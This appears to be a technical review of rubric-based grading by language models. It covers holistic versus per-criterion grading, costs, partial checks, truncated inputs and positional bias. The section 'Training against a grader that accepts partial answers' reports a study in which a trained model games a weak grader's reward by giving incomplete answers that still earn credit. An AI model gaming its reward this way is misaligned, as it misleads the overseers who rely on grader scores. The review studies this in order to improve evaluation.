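In the *single rubric* method, which is holistic grading with the rubric in view, the model receives the whole rubric in one request and gives a justification and one score. The *list-of-items* method is per-criterion grading with yes/no verdicts. In *criteria decomposition*, another model rewrites the rubric as a tree of new criteria and subcriteria, and software tunes their weights on 85 synthetic examples. Dev and colleagues also used software to rewrite the prompt, through metaprompting and DSPy, but the results were generally no better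 than with the original rubric and sometimes much worse.

Their best-known result is a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error compared with weaker graders, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and the older model Prometheus on HarmBench. Those graders also used the single rubric, so the reduction shows the benefit of a stronger model and does not compare the single rubric with splitting.

The direct comparison with per-criterion grading covers only the two biology tasks. The table gives the error of each grader, where lower is better.

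| Grader | BioTAQ, single rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | TwistDNA, single rubric | TwistDNA, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On BioTAQ, grading one criterion at a time helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. With only 48 answers, most of these differences are well within the margin of error, and only Haiku's improvement is large. On TwistDNA, grading the whole rubric at once worked better for every model. This may be because the TwistDNA score measures how far an agent got through a task whose steps build on one another, so a grader that judges each step separately loses some of the context.

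BioTAQ also provides the evidence for a possible exception for long lists, since the error of item-by-item grading fell as the number of items grew. However, there was only one question at each length from 17 to 22, and some of the decline is expected because a single wrong verdict changes the score by 50 points on a list of two items and by 5 points on a list of 20. Dev and colleagues recommend the single rubric as the default and suggest trying the list-of-items method with small models or long lists, after checking that it works better on the task.

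Dev and colleagues tried criteria decomposition on two tasks, and it did worse than the single rubric with all five models on both. On PERSUADE the difference ranged from 0.2 points for GPT-4.1 to 4.4 for Haiku. On HarmBench the error was 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. This is weak evidence against per-criterion grading, because decomposition replaces the experts' rubric with a different one. The HarmBench rubric also contains rules that override everything else, such as that a refusal scores 0. A weighted sum of nine subcriteria cannot easily reproduce such a rule, because a refusal may still earn points on some of them.

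### More criteria, or better ones

Criteria can be made finer without being sent to the grader separately, and Han and colleagues tested this in DEER, which grades research reports on 101 detailed rubric items. The grader gives each item a score from 1 to 10 with a short reason and returns the results in one structured reply. Two domain experts rated each of 45 reports, and the researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of five language models while adding one component at a time.

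| Grading prompt | Correlation with experts | Agreement on which report is better |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.63 | 68% |
| With broad dimensions | 0.66 | 77% |
| With detailed rubric items | 0.64 | 76% |
| With expert guidance as well | 0.73 | 84% |

The correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.64 with the detailed items. This drop is small compared with the variation among the five graders, whose correlations had a standard deviation of 0.12 at that stage, so it is safer to conclude that the detailed items didn't help than that they did harm.

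Expert guidance made a much bigger difference, and graders also agreed more with one another once they had it. For each task, a specialist listed what an adequate report should cover, in statements that a grader can check against the text. This list is in effect a second rubric, specific to the question. The 101 fixed items apply to every report, whatever its subject, so they don't include the particular facts or arguments a good answer needs. The improvement in DEER therefore came from more specific criteria, and dividing each item of a general rubric further probably helps little.

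### Why the results differ

Model strength is one possible explanation, and some of the evidence supports it. Batching mainly harmed the smaller of Zhang and colleagues' graders, and on BioTAQ only the smaller models gained from splitting. But GPT-4.1 appears in both studies that seem to conflict. Pan and colleagues found it about 12 points more accurate with separate requests, while Dev and colleagues found its error with separate requests 2.4 points higher on BioTAQ and 4.8 points higher on TwistDNA. Something besides model strength must explain this difference.

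The main difference is what they measured. Pan and colleagues count wrong verdicts, whereas Dev and colleagues measure the error in the total. Suppose a grader wrongly passes *a* criteria and wrongly fails *b* criteria out of *N*, all of equal weight. Then

$$\text{share of wrong verdicts} = \frac{a+b}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{error in the total} = \frac{a-b}{N}$$

The school-meals report, for example, meets 12 of 20 criteria. When asked to grade the whole rubric in one request, the grader wrongly passes three criteria and wrongly fails three others. It gets 70% of the verdicts right, and its total of 60% is exactly correct. With a separate request for each criterion, it still wrongly passes three but wrongly fails none. It gets 85% of the verdicts right, but its total is 75%, which is 15 points too high. Separate requests would therefore look better in a study that measured the accuracy of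 verdicts but worse in one that measured the accuracy of totals.

Halo complicates this, because errors cancel out only if they don't all go in the same direction. Suppose 10% of the verdicts on 20 criteria are wrong, with wrong passes and wrong failures equally common overall. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors on any two criteria, the standard deviation of the error in the total, as a fraction of the full score, is

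$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1\,(1+19\rho)}{20}}$$

With independent errors this is about 7 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.15 it is 14 points, and with 0.3 it is 18. A grader's total can therefore be far less reliable at the same verdict accuracy if a good or bad impression of a document affects all its verdicts. Splitting the rubric could then improve the total by making the errors more independent, even if average verdict accuracy stayed the same.

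Some rubrics are easier to grade one criterion at a time than others. BioTAQ's lists of required items are easy to separate, and so are most of the criteria in the school-meals rubric. The PERSUADE rubric, by contrast, describes each score level as a combination of argument, organisation, vocabulary and grammar, and an essay receives a 3 if it has "one or more" of several weaknesses. To grade it one criterion at a time, someone would have to invent the separate criteria and their weights.

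None of the direct comparisons used a leading model of late 2026. If the pattern among small and large graders continues, current models should lose less by grading a whole rubric at once, but that is an extrapolation from models one or two generations old.

### Requests and cost

The school-meals report has 12,000 words, or roughly 16,000 tokens. Suppose the instructions take another 500 tokens and each of the 20 criteria takes 25. The table shows how much text the grader has to read. Many providers charge less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, so the last column counts repeated text at a tenth of the normal price.

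| Method | Requests | Tokens read | Equivalent tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric | 1 | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| Groups of five criteria | 4 | 66,500 | about 22,000 |
| One criterion each | 20 | 330,500 | about 48,000 |

Per-criterion grading reads 19 times as much text as whole-rubric grading, so its input costs 19 times as much without a discount for repeated text and just under three times as much with one. The discount applies only if the prompt puts the report and instructions first and the criterion last, because only an identical beginning counts as repeated. The verdicts and reasons add up to about the same length in all three cases, but a model that reasons at length before answering may repeat much of that reasoning in every request.

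For a single report, grading one criterion at a time costs only cents more than grading the whole rubric at once, or at most a few dollars more. Dev and colleagues paid about $0.16 to have GPT-4.1 grade all 48 BioTAQ answers with the single rubric, compared with $240 for one non-expert human grader. Even at 20 times the price, the model would cost little more than $3. Training requires far more grading. Zhang and colleagues had about 17,000 medical questions for training and sampled eight responses to each question they used. With 20 criteria, one pass through all the questions would take 136,000 requests for whole rubrics or 2.7 million for single criteria.

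Groups of five are a reasonable compromise on cost, though the closest evidence for their accuracy comes from DEER, which grouped claims rather than rubric criteria. Another option is to send a criterion separately only if graders have disagreed about it, as Pan and colleagues did to save money when they built their benchmark. If two graders each mark the school-meals report in one request and disagree on three criteria, three further requests bring the total to about 84,000 tokens, a quarter of the undiscounted cost of full splitting. However, this method never rechecks a criterion that both graders got wrong in the same way, for instance because both overlooked the same sentence.

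Organisations should not mix scores from different methods. Sunkavalli had 11 models mark the same Brazilian essays twice, once with five separate scores and once with a single overall score. The change of format alone made some models stricter and others more lenient, with shifts ranging from −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations of the human marks. Whole-rubric and per-criterion requests may differ in the same way, though the study did not compare them. If half the reports in a batch are graded each way, some of the difference between their scores may come from the format.

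## Criteria that are only partly checked

Even a grader that receives one criterion per request can make a *partial check*, returning a verdict after examining only some of what the criterion requires. Suppose the rubric for the school-meals report includes "names three risks and gives a mitigation for each". The report names rising food prices, staff shortages and low take-up among pupils. It proposes fixed-price contracts to control food prices and a shared pool of kitchen staff to cover shortages. For low take-up, it proposes only that schools monitor the numbers, which would reveal the problem but not reduce it.

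| Step | Complete check | Partial check |
|---|---|---|
| Count the risks | Three | Three |
| Mitigation for food prices | Fixed-price contracts | Fixed-price contracts |
| Mitigation for staff shortages | Shared pool of staff | Not examined |
| Mitigation for low take-up | None, only monitoring | Not examined |
| Verdict | Not met | Met |

A partial check gives a wrong verdict only if the unexamined part would have changed it. If the report had also proposed a way to raise take-up, the partial check and a full one would both have returned "met". A grader that checks only part of a criterion can therefore agree with human markers on complete documents and clearly inadequate ones, but misjudge partly complete ones. Skipping conditions leads to wrong passes when all of them must hold, and to wrong failures when at least one must, because the grader may stop before it reaches the condition that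 holds.

### Training against a grader that accepts partial answers

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens when a model trains on such verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions that each had their own rubric. In each subject, one run used rewards from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used rewards from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The grader received all of a question's criteria in one request and was told to return "true" for a criterion only if the response met every part of it.

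Every 25 training steps, the researchers tested the model on 300 questions per subject. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses but did not affect training. The researchers counted a credit as wrong if the training grader passed a criterion it had failed at the previous test, while all three panel models judged it unmet.

With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed about the same rise in medicine under the weak grader.

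The rise makes sense given how the reward works. Let *p*<sub>none</sub>, *p*<sub>part</sub> and *p*<sub>all</sub> be the probabilities that the grader passes a response that meets none, part or all of a criterion with weight *w*. The expected gains are

$$\text{none to part: } w\,(p_{\text{part}}-p_{\text{none}}) \qquad\qquad \text{part to all: } w\,(p_{\text{all}}-p_{\text{part}})$$

A perfect grader passes only complete answers, so a partial answer earns nothing. Suppose instead that a grader passes 80% of partial answers, 95% of complete ones and no others. If a criterion asks for three risks and their mitigations, naming the risks alone earns 0.80 of the weight on average, and adding all the mitigations earns only another 0.15. With ten equal criteria, a response that half-satisfies all of them would average 8.0 points, while one that fully satisfies five and ignores the rest would average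 4.75. Training would therefore favour the response with ten half-answers.

Results on a separate benchmark suggest that the weak grader's errors harmed the model trained with it. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, that model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader kept nearly all of its improvement.

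### What the graders wrongly accepted

Mahmoud and colleagues classified all 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. The examples in the table come from the school-meals report, not from the study.

| Error | Share | Example of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Part of a compound criterion accepted** | **36.0%** | |
| One condition skipped | 32.9% | Sample size given, dates of data collection missing |
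| Too few items | 3.1% | Two risks named instead of three |
| **Unstated content treated as stated** | **34.6%** | |
| Claim inferred from context | 17.9% | "Schools signed up" accepted as a statement that they could withdraw |
| Supporting element missing | 16.6% | A recommendation without the required reason |
| **Imprecise matching** | **29.4%** | |
| Related concept accepted | 8.3% | Pupils enrolled accepted as pupils who ate the meals |
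| Only the topic matched | 21.1% | A passage about costs accepted as the cost per meal |

The boundaries between these groups are loose. A recommendation without its required reason also satisfies only part of a criterion, and if such recommendations are included, partial checks account for 52.6% of the cases. The study's sample descriptions of an inferred claim and a substituted concept are almost the same, since in both the grader's error is accepting "broad plausibility".

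The weak grader produced about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but their mixes of errors were nearly identical and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in rubric checking, rather than blind spots of one model. The similarity could also arise because both graders used the same rubrics, which gave them the same opportunities for each kind of error. The classification method may also have hidden real differences between the graders. GPT-5.4 described each failure in one sentence, leaving out the subject matter, and the smaller GPT-5.4-nano sorted these sentences into categories.

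The reference verdicts also came from models. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the panel's unanimous rejections reached a macro-F1 of about 0.80, compared with about 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B. The panel therefore matched the experts no better than GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training grader, and some of the credits the panel rejected in that grader's runs may have been right. The 36.0% is also a share of wrong passes only, so it doesn't show how often graders check compound criteria only in part. That would require a count of the compound criteria they checked properly.

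Even the strong grader could not penalise faults that the rubric left out. After medical training with this grader, the panel models preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. They rated the trained model's responses as more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of content, so the model could gain by adding material and lost little for errors or padding. Overall quality still declined only about half as much as it did with the weak grader.

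### Overlooked and invented requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a study with human reference verdicts, found partial checks in much stronger graders. It collected 2,458 pairs of a criterion and a piece of work by an AI agent, either a research report (averaging 7,100 tokens) or the full record of a coding session (averaging 49,400). Two groups of people labelled every pair independently and then resolved their disagreements. The best graders did about as well as the individual groups, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on reports (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 89.4% on coding (GPT-5.4).

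The researchers read the remaining errors and found two main patterns, but they don't give counts for either. Graders treated partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion, and they added requirements that the criterion did not contain.

One criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and its findings on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion instead. Another criterion required all the information in a report to fall within 2019–2023. Gemini accepted the report's stated time frame and missed older evidence in the text. In a coding session, a third criterion required the agent to merge repetitive tests. GPT-5.4 recognized that the agent had merged some but did not account for others that were still repetitive.

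Claude Opus 4.7 made the opposite mistake when it failed a report for not explicitly calling a filter on GitHub a necessary mitigation measure. The report described the filter correctly, and the criterion did not require those words.

Before they began, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, so compound wording cannot explain all the partial checks. The criterion about 2019–2023 has a single condition, but the grader must apply it to every piece of evidence in the report. A single condition can require dozens of checks when it contains a word such as "all", "every" or "each".

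The errors differed from grader to grader. Peng and colleagues found that three of the strongest graders, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared on average only 16.1% of their errors on reports and 20.6% on coding. A second grader from another company would therefore often disagree where the first was wrong, and a person could review those disagreements. Asking the same grader again is less useful. GPT-OSS-120B usually gave the wrong answer on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and on those a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, while a majority of seven votes was right only 2.4% of the time.

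### Stricter instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the grader in the prompt not to give partial credit. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instructs its grader that "partial satisfaction is 0" and warns it that words such as "only", "every" and "each" are not interchangeable. Such a rule does not guarantee a complete check. Mahmoud and colleagues gave their graders a similar rule and still found thousands of skipped conditions.

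Peng and colleagues compared their standard prompt with a strict version that required each criterion to be met explicitly and completely. On research reports, the strict prompt made four of six graders less accurate, with changes ranging from −4.0 to +1.0 percentage points. On coding, changes ranged from −9.2 points for Kimi K2.6 to +11.8 for Qwen3.5-27B. One likely reason for the losses is that a grader told to reject anything implicit will also reject sound paraphrases, replacing wrong passes with wrong failures. A strict prompt is worth testing on a sample before adopting it.

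A criterion's wording can also lead graders to check only part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues told their graders that a response need not cover every example after "such as", "for example" or "including". Under that rule, a report could meet "covers the programme's costs, including kitchen equipment" without mentioning kitchen equipment. If the equipment is compulsory, the rubric should give it its own criterion.

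### One condition per criterion

Guides for rubric writers usually recommend splitting criteria that combine several requirements. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to identify George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms. It splits this into one criterion for each fact. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats a criterion as faulty if it combines requirements that a grader could score separately and has no rule for partial credit.

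Bundled criteria are common even in rubrics written by experts, but estimates vary. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) used models to look for them among the 1,135 physician-written criteria of HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria, while a majority of five models agreed on only 11.3%.

Dixit and Hosseini then split the bundled criteria, divided the points equally among the parts and had the same grader mark the same responses again. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, because a response that met one of several options now earned only a fraction of the marks instead of all of them. The ranking of the six models they compared did not change.

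These shifts come from a new scoring rule and do not show that the verdicts became more accurate. The school-meals report correctly fails the criterion on sample size and dates, and scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. If the rubric splits that criterion into two worth half a point each, a flawless grader gives the report 12.5, or 62.5%. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the rubric's author may have intended an all-or-nothing rule, for example where half a safety instruction is useless.

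Software can keep the original rule by requesting a verdict on each part and recording "met" only if every part passes. This reduces wrong passes but adds wrong failures. Suppose a criterion has six parts and the grader judges each part correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors. A report that lacks one part passes less than 3% of the time, but a report that meets all six passes only 83% of the time (0.97<sup>6</sup>).

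Splitting a compound criterion can also remove context. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, edited good responses to violate particular criteria and asked graders to identify exactly those violations. The graders saw each criterion either alone or with the broader headings above it. The headings helped in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, the share of responses in which the grader found the single violated criterion and no others rose from 26.8% to 30.8%. Qian and colleagues also had graders check the headings first and examine only the branches that looked faulty. This did worse than judging each criterion alone in all six comparisons, because when a grader wrongly passed a heading, it never checked the criteria below. If someone splits a compound criterion, each request should probably still show the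 original wording, and the grader should check every part.

Some conditions lose their meaning when they are split into separate criteria. If "names three risks and gives a mitigation for each" becomes "names three risks" and "gives three mitigations", a report that names three risks but gives all three mitigations for one of them, food prices, passes both. The rubric's writer cannot prepare one criterion per risk, because the risks vary from report to report. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) requires every criterion to make sense without any other criterion or verdict, so the second criterion cannot refer back to the first. For criteria like this one, the grader has to find the items in the document and then check each of them.

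### Quoted evidence

A prompt can require the grader to quote a passage for each condition. In the risks example, the grader would have to quote three mitigations, and an empty third field would show that one was missing. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a similar system in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. The grader marks each checklist item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. Software then checks the citations against the text where it can.

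With GPT-4o on one set of student essays, the system raised quadratic weighted kappa with human scores from 0.44 to 0.71. This version of Cohen's kappa measures agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. However, the system also fixed the checklist in advance and adjusted its scores to match human marks on 200 essays, so the gain cannot be attributed to the evidence alone.

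Software can confirm that a quotation appears in the report, but not that it satisfies the condition. A careless grader could enter the sentence about monitoring take-up as the third mitigation, and it would pass the software's check because it does appear in the report. Quotations also work poorly for criteria about "all" or "every". One sentence from 2017 proves that a report breaks the 2019–2023 rule, but no single quotation can prove that the report follows it.

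The grader should also start from the claims in the reference rather than those in the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested graders on incomplete answers made by cutting a reference answer in half. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in the answer and checked each against the reference, it labelled 16% of these answers as partial. When it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer, it labelled 87% as partial. The second method closely matches the way Zhang made the incomplete answers, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. The difference still makes sense, because claims missing from an answer don't appear in a list of its claims.

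### Extracting the components before scoring

*AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for evidence from the scoring. One of its tasks asks students to draw a conclusion from an experiment on stretching plastics and suggest two improvements. A first request produces a structured record of whether the conclusion is valid, which improvements the student suggests and how many. A second request uses this record, the answer and the rubric to produce the score.

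The researchers compared this method with a single request for a score, using three models on three sets of short answers and one set of essays of about 350 words. The table gives agreement with human scores, again as quadratic weighted kappa, without and with the extraction step.

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.15 → 0.26 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
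| Biology | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.70 → 0.66 |
| English | 0.54 → 0.63 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.42 → 0.49 |
| Essays | 0.25 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.19 | 0.43 → 0.58 |

Agreement rose in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six on English answers and essays, where the rubrics have the most components. It fell in two of the three comparisons on biology, where the rubric mainly requires counting key elements. GPT-4o's kappa on essays improved, but it matched the human score exactly on slightly fewer essays (26.9%, down from 28.0%).

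Hong and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on a different set of essays and got less encouraging results. Compared with direct scoring, AutoSCORE raised kappa from 0.20 to 0.35 for the small Llama model and made almost no difference for GPT-4o-mini. It lowered kappa from 0.48 to 0.46 for the large Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.39 for GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and neither study tested long reports, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would do on the school-meals report.

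An error in the record can carry over into the score. On a sample of 258 science answers, the extraction step counted the same number of improvements to the experiment's design as human annotators in only 71.7% of cases. In the paper's example, a student suggests specifying both the type of plastic in each sample and the weight hung from each clamp. The record lists only the suggestion about weight, and the answer gets 2 points out of 3. The grader may have rejected the other suggestion as no real improvement or may have missed it, and the record doesn't show which. A more useful record would list every possible improvement the grader found, with a reason for each one it rejected.

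## Sections of a long document that the grader overlooks

A short science answer has only a few sentences that a grader could miss. The school-meals report has about 600, and only one, in the middle of the costs section, gives the number of schools that left the study. If the grader returns "not met" for the criterion that requires this number, the software may have cut off the report before that sentence, or the model may have received the sentence without it affecting the verdict. Length and polish can cause the opposite error, where the grader passes a thorough-looking report without finding the required content.

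These causes need different remedies. Changing the prompt can't restore text that the software removed, and a larger context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) doesn't help if the model received the text but overlooked it.

### Text that never reaches the model

Developers often shorten a document before sending it to a model, to save money or to stay within the context window. They may truncate it, keeping only the first part, or use a search step that selects some passages and drops the rest.

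In *UNH @ Rag4Reports*, Tran, McCarthy and colleagues describe several graders that students at the University of New Hampshire built for a contest. The contest ranked systems that search for documents and write reports from them. One grader keeps the first 1,000 characters (roughly 160 words) of each of the first 20 documents a system retrieved. A small model splits the topic into sub-questions and gives each a 2, 1 or 0, depending on whether this text answers it fully, partly or not at all. The request doesn't include the report, so the grader scores only how well the search covered the topic.

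An answer that starts after the first 1,000 characters of a document cannot raise this score. Even so, the grader ranked the systems fairly well on the development data, where its ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.61 with a reference ranking by coverage of required facts (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Another of the students' graders, which checks claims against the full documents, reached 0.63. The two graders differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of truncation. A ranking also averages over many topics, so it can stay accurate even when truncation makes the verdict on a single criterion wrong.

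The school-meals report has about 72,000 characters, or 12,000 per section. A limit of 40,000 characters would keep the background, methods, results and the first third of the costs section. The text would end about 2,000 characters before the sentence on schools leaving the study, and the grader would receive none of the limitations or recommendations.

*Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested models on questions about multi-page documents. Removing a single page that the answer depended on lowered accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%, and the remaining pages rarely made up for the loss.

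Cutting the middle of a long document is no safer than cutting the end. Some developers prefer to cut the middle because models use it less reliably, but *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that models can still use information there. If the answer is in the middle, the cut removes it.

Recording what a model reads lets researchers distinguish text it skipped from text it misjudged. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) did this for a system that chooses which paragraphs to read before it answers a question. Of 6,000 answers, 2,758 did not match the reference. In 1,248 of these (45%), the system had skipped at least one necessary paragraph, although all of them were available. In the other 1,510, it had read everything it needed. Some of those answers may have been right but worded differently from the reference, because the test required an exact match.

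Anyone running a grader can do something similar by saving each request and comparing it with the original file. This check takes very little effort and finds every truncated section.

Sending a grader more material can also lower its accuracy. In the multi-page experiment, adding irrelevant pages lowered one model's accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested the effect of also giving a grader the source that a text draws on. The source improved verdicts on all eleven sets of claims in one test. In another analysis, it raised the share of errors found by 21 percentage points on average when the evidence was entirely outside the text, but lowered it by 10 points when the evidence was entirely in the text. That relationship was fragile, but it suggests that a grader checking whether the school-meals report states its sample size doesn't need the underlying survey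 data.

### Fewer errors reported in longer inputs

The clearest evidence that graders overlook text they were given comes from research on translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked models to mark every error in machine translations, with its type and severity. They gave the models the same translations as short segments (averaging about 100 tokens, source and translation together), as whole documents (about 500) and as random groups of five documents (about 2,700). A consistent grader would have marked about the same number of errors each time.

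Domhan and Zhu found that the models marked far fewer errors in longer inputs. They also compared the resulting rankings of translation systems with rankings based on human annotations. For Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, the share of system pairs in the right order fell as inputs grew longer.

The table covers two other models. The error counts are estimates, calculated by multiplying each run's duration by the reported number of errors marked per second. "Focus sentence" is one of the remedies.

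| Model and prompt | Errors marked, one document | Errors marked, five documents | Pairs ranked correctly, one document | Pairs ranked correctly, five documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, standard | 64,000 | 23,000 | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, focus sentence | 120,000 | 116,000 | 80.6% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, standard | 73,000 | 37,000 | 82.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, focus sentence | 148,000 | 142,000 | 85.0% | 86.6% |

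With the standard prompt, Qwen marked about 64% fewer errors when it received five documents at once, but it ranked the systems no worse. A grader can overlook most of the faults in a text and still rank systems as well as before if it overlooks them about equally for every system, so checking only the ranking would not reveal the missed errors.

Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models default to the usual length of a chat reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's list of errors for a whole document averaged about 300 tokens, while its lists for the separate segments added up to about 1,000. In a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, 99% of replies were shorter than 516 tokens. If this explanation is right, the models may have detected errors that they did not list. The result would then apply most directly to prompts such as "list all the faults in this report", where a longer document should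 get a longer reply. A grader with 20 yes/no criteria may be less affected, because it writes 20 verdicts whatever the length of the report.

Two remedies worked. In *focus sentence prompting*, the model receives the full source and translation but evaluates only one sentence per request. This kept the number of marked errors nearly constant and raised ranking accuracy by 12 percentage points for the smallest model on groups of five documents. It also took 2 to 4.5 times as long as the standard prompt in the runs shown above. The second remedy was to fine-tune GPT-4o on 43,307 human-annotated examples of all three sizes. The fine-tuned model marked fewer errors than the prompted ones but ranked the systems well at every length, so a grader doesn't need to mark many errors to rank systems well.

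Adding five worked examples of about the same length as the input barely helped. Asking for an overall quality score along with the errors helped only when the prompt also focused on one sentence at a time.

Graders also find fewer faults in longer business documents. He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, planted 4,123 errors in 973 Chinese financial documents, such as impossible dates, wrong units and contradictory figures. The best F1 score was 59.7% on industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% on bond prospectuses, which are among the longest documents in the study. Prospectuses are also harder to understand than research reports, so length may not explain the whole gap. The translation experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of length because the text stayed the same.

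### Position in the document

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models answering questions from several documents used information at the beginning or end of the input more reliably than information in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports, in its summary of later work, that the effect varies with the model, the task and the length of the text, and that some models favour the beginning while others favour the end.

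The effect may come from how these models are built. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) shows mathematically that a transformer, the design behind current language models, gives the middle of its input less influence even before training. In a small model, this dip in influence became relatively deeper over the first 100 training steps. The paper leaves open whether training designed to remove the dip could do so.

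Experiments on newer models suggest that developers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) hid a school-level maths problem in the middle or at the end of other text. The table gives the share of 50 problems that each model solved when the other text was about 64,000 tokens of solved maths problems.

| Developer | Older model, end | Older model, middle | Newer model, end | Newer model, middle |
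|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 96% | 8% | 100% | 68% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 90% | 56% | 96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek | 98% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 98% | 92% | 94% | 96% |

Three of the four newer models did about equally well in the middle and at the end. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four did worse in the middle, by 16 to 56 percentage points. Among the five models that Zhang and colleagues tested first, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. Similar text nearby therefore seems to cause much of the difficulty. The school-meals report has plenty of similar text, such as several tables that each give a count of schools.

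However, these models had lost track of the question rather than the evidence for an answer. For a grader, the question is the criterion, which normally comes before or after the report. When the text was about 8,000 tokens long, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal accuracy. This is a good reason to put the criterion after the report, an order that also qualifies for the discount on repeated text.

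Putting the instructions after a long document may lead a grader to overlook the document's beginning. In *MGAL* (2026), models had to fill in sentences missing from a long text, with the instructions at the end. They left the most blanks unfilled near the beginning, furthest from the instructions. Moving the instructions reduced omissions near their new position. A prompt could therefore state the general task before the report and the criterion after it, although a grader's results may differ from those on a fill-in task.

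Finding planted errors is closer to grading. He et al. divided their documents into thirds and compared how well nine model versions found the errors in each. Six did worst in the middle third, and the middle tied for lowest for a seventh. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored 22.7 at the beginning, 13.1 in the middle and 20.6 at the end. GPT-3.5, however, did best in the middle. All nine are small or old, so the pattern may not hold for current graders.

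A fault's position can also affect how much a grader deducts for it once found. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models score the similarity, from 0 to 100, between short texts and copies with one sentence changed. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5 or 6 points more when the change came in the first half. For the other five, including three GPT-5.6 models and Claude 5 Sonnet, the difference was about one point at most. Removing the descriptions of score ranges from the prompt reduced Gemma's largest difference from 6.0 points to 0.9, so the effect depends on the prompt as well as the model.

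The same experiment shows why a high overall score does not prove that a grader missed a fault. Aksoy and colleagues found that changing one sentence affected the score less in longer texts. For texts of 15 to 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least 90 points to 99% of pairs that differed only by one negated sentence, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. Sol may have detected the change but given it little weight among so many identical sentences. A separate verdict on the relevant rubric criterion would prevent this dilution.

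### Length and polish taken as coverage

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested whether graders agree with people about long texts. Their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, combines six datasets with 1,966 outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, whereas the outputs in each earlier benchmark they list average fewer than 450. Experts provided the reference judgements by scoring, ranking or comparing the outputs, or by checking their final answers.

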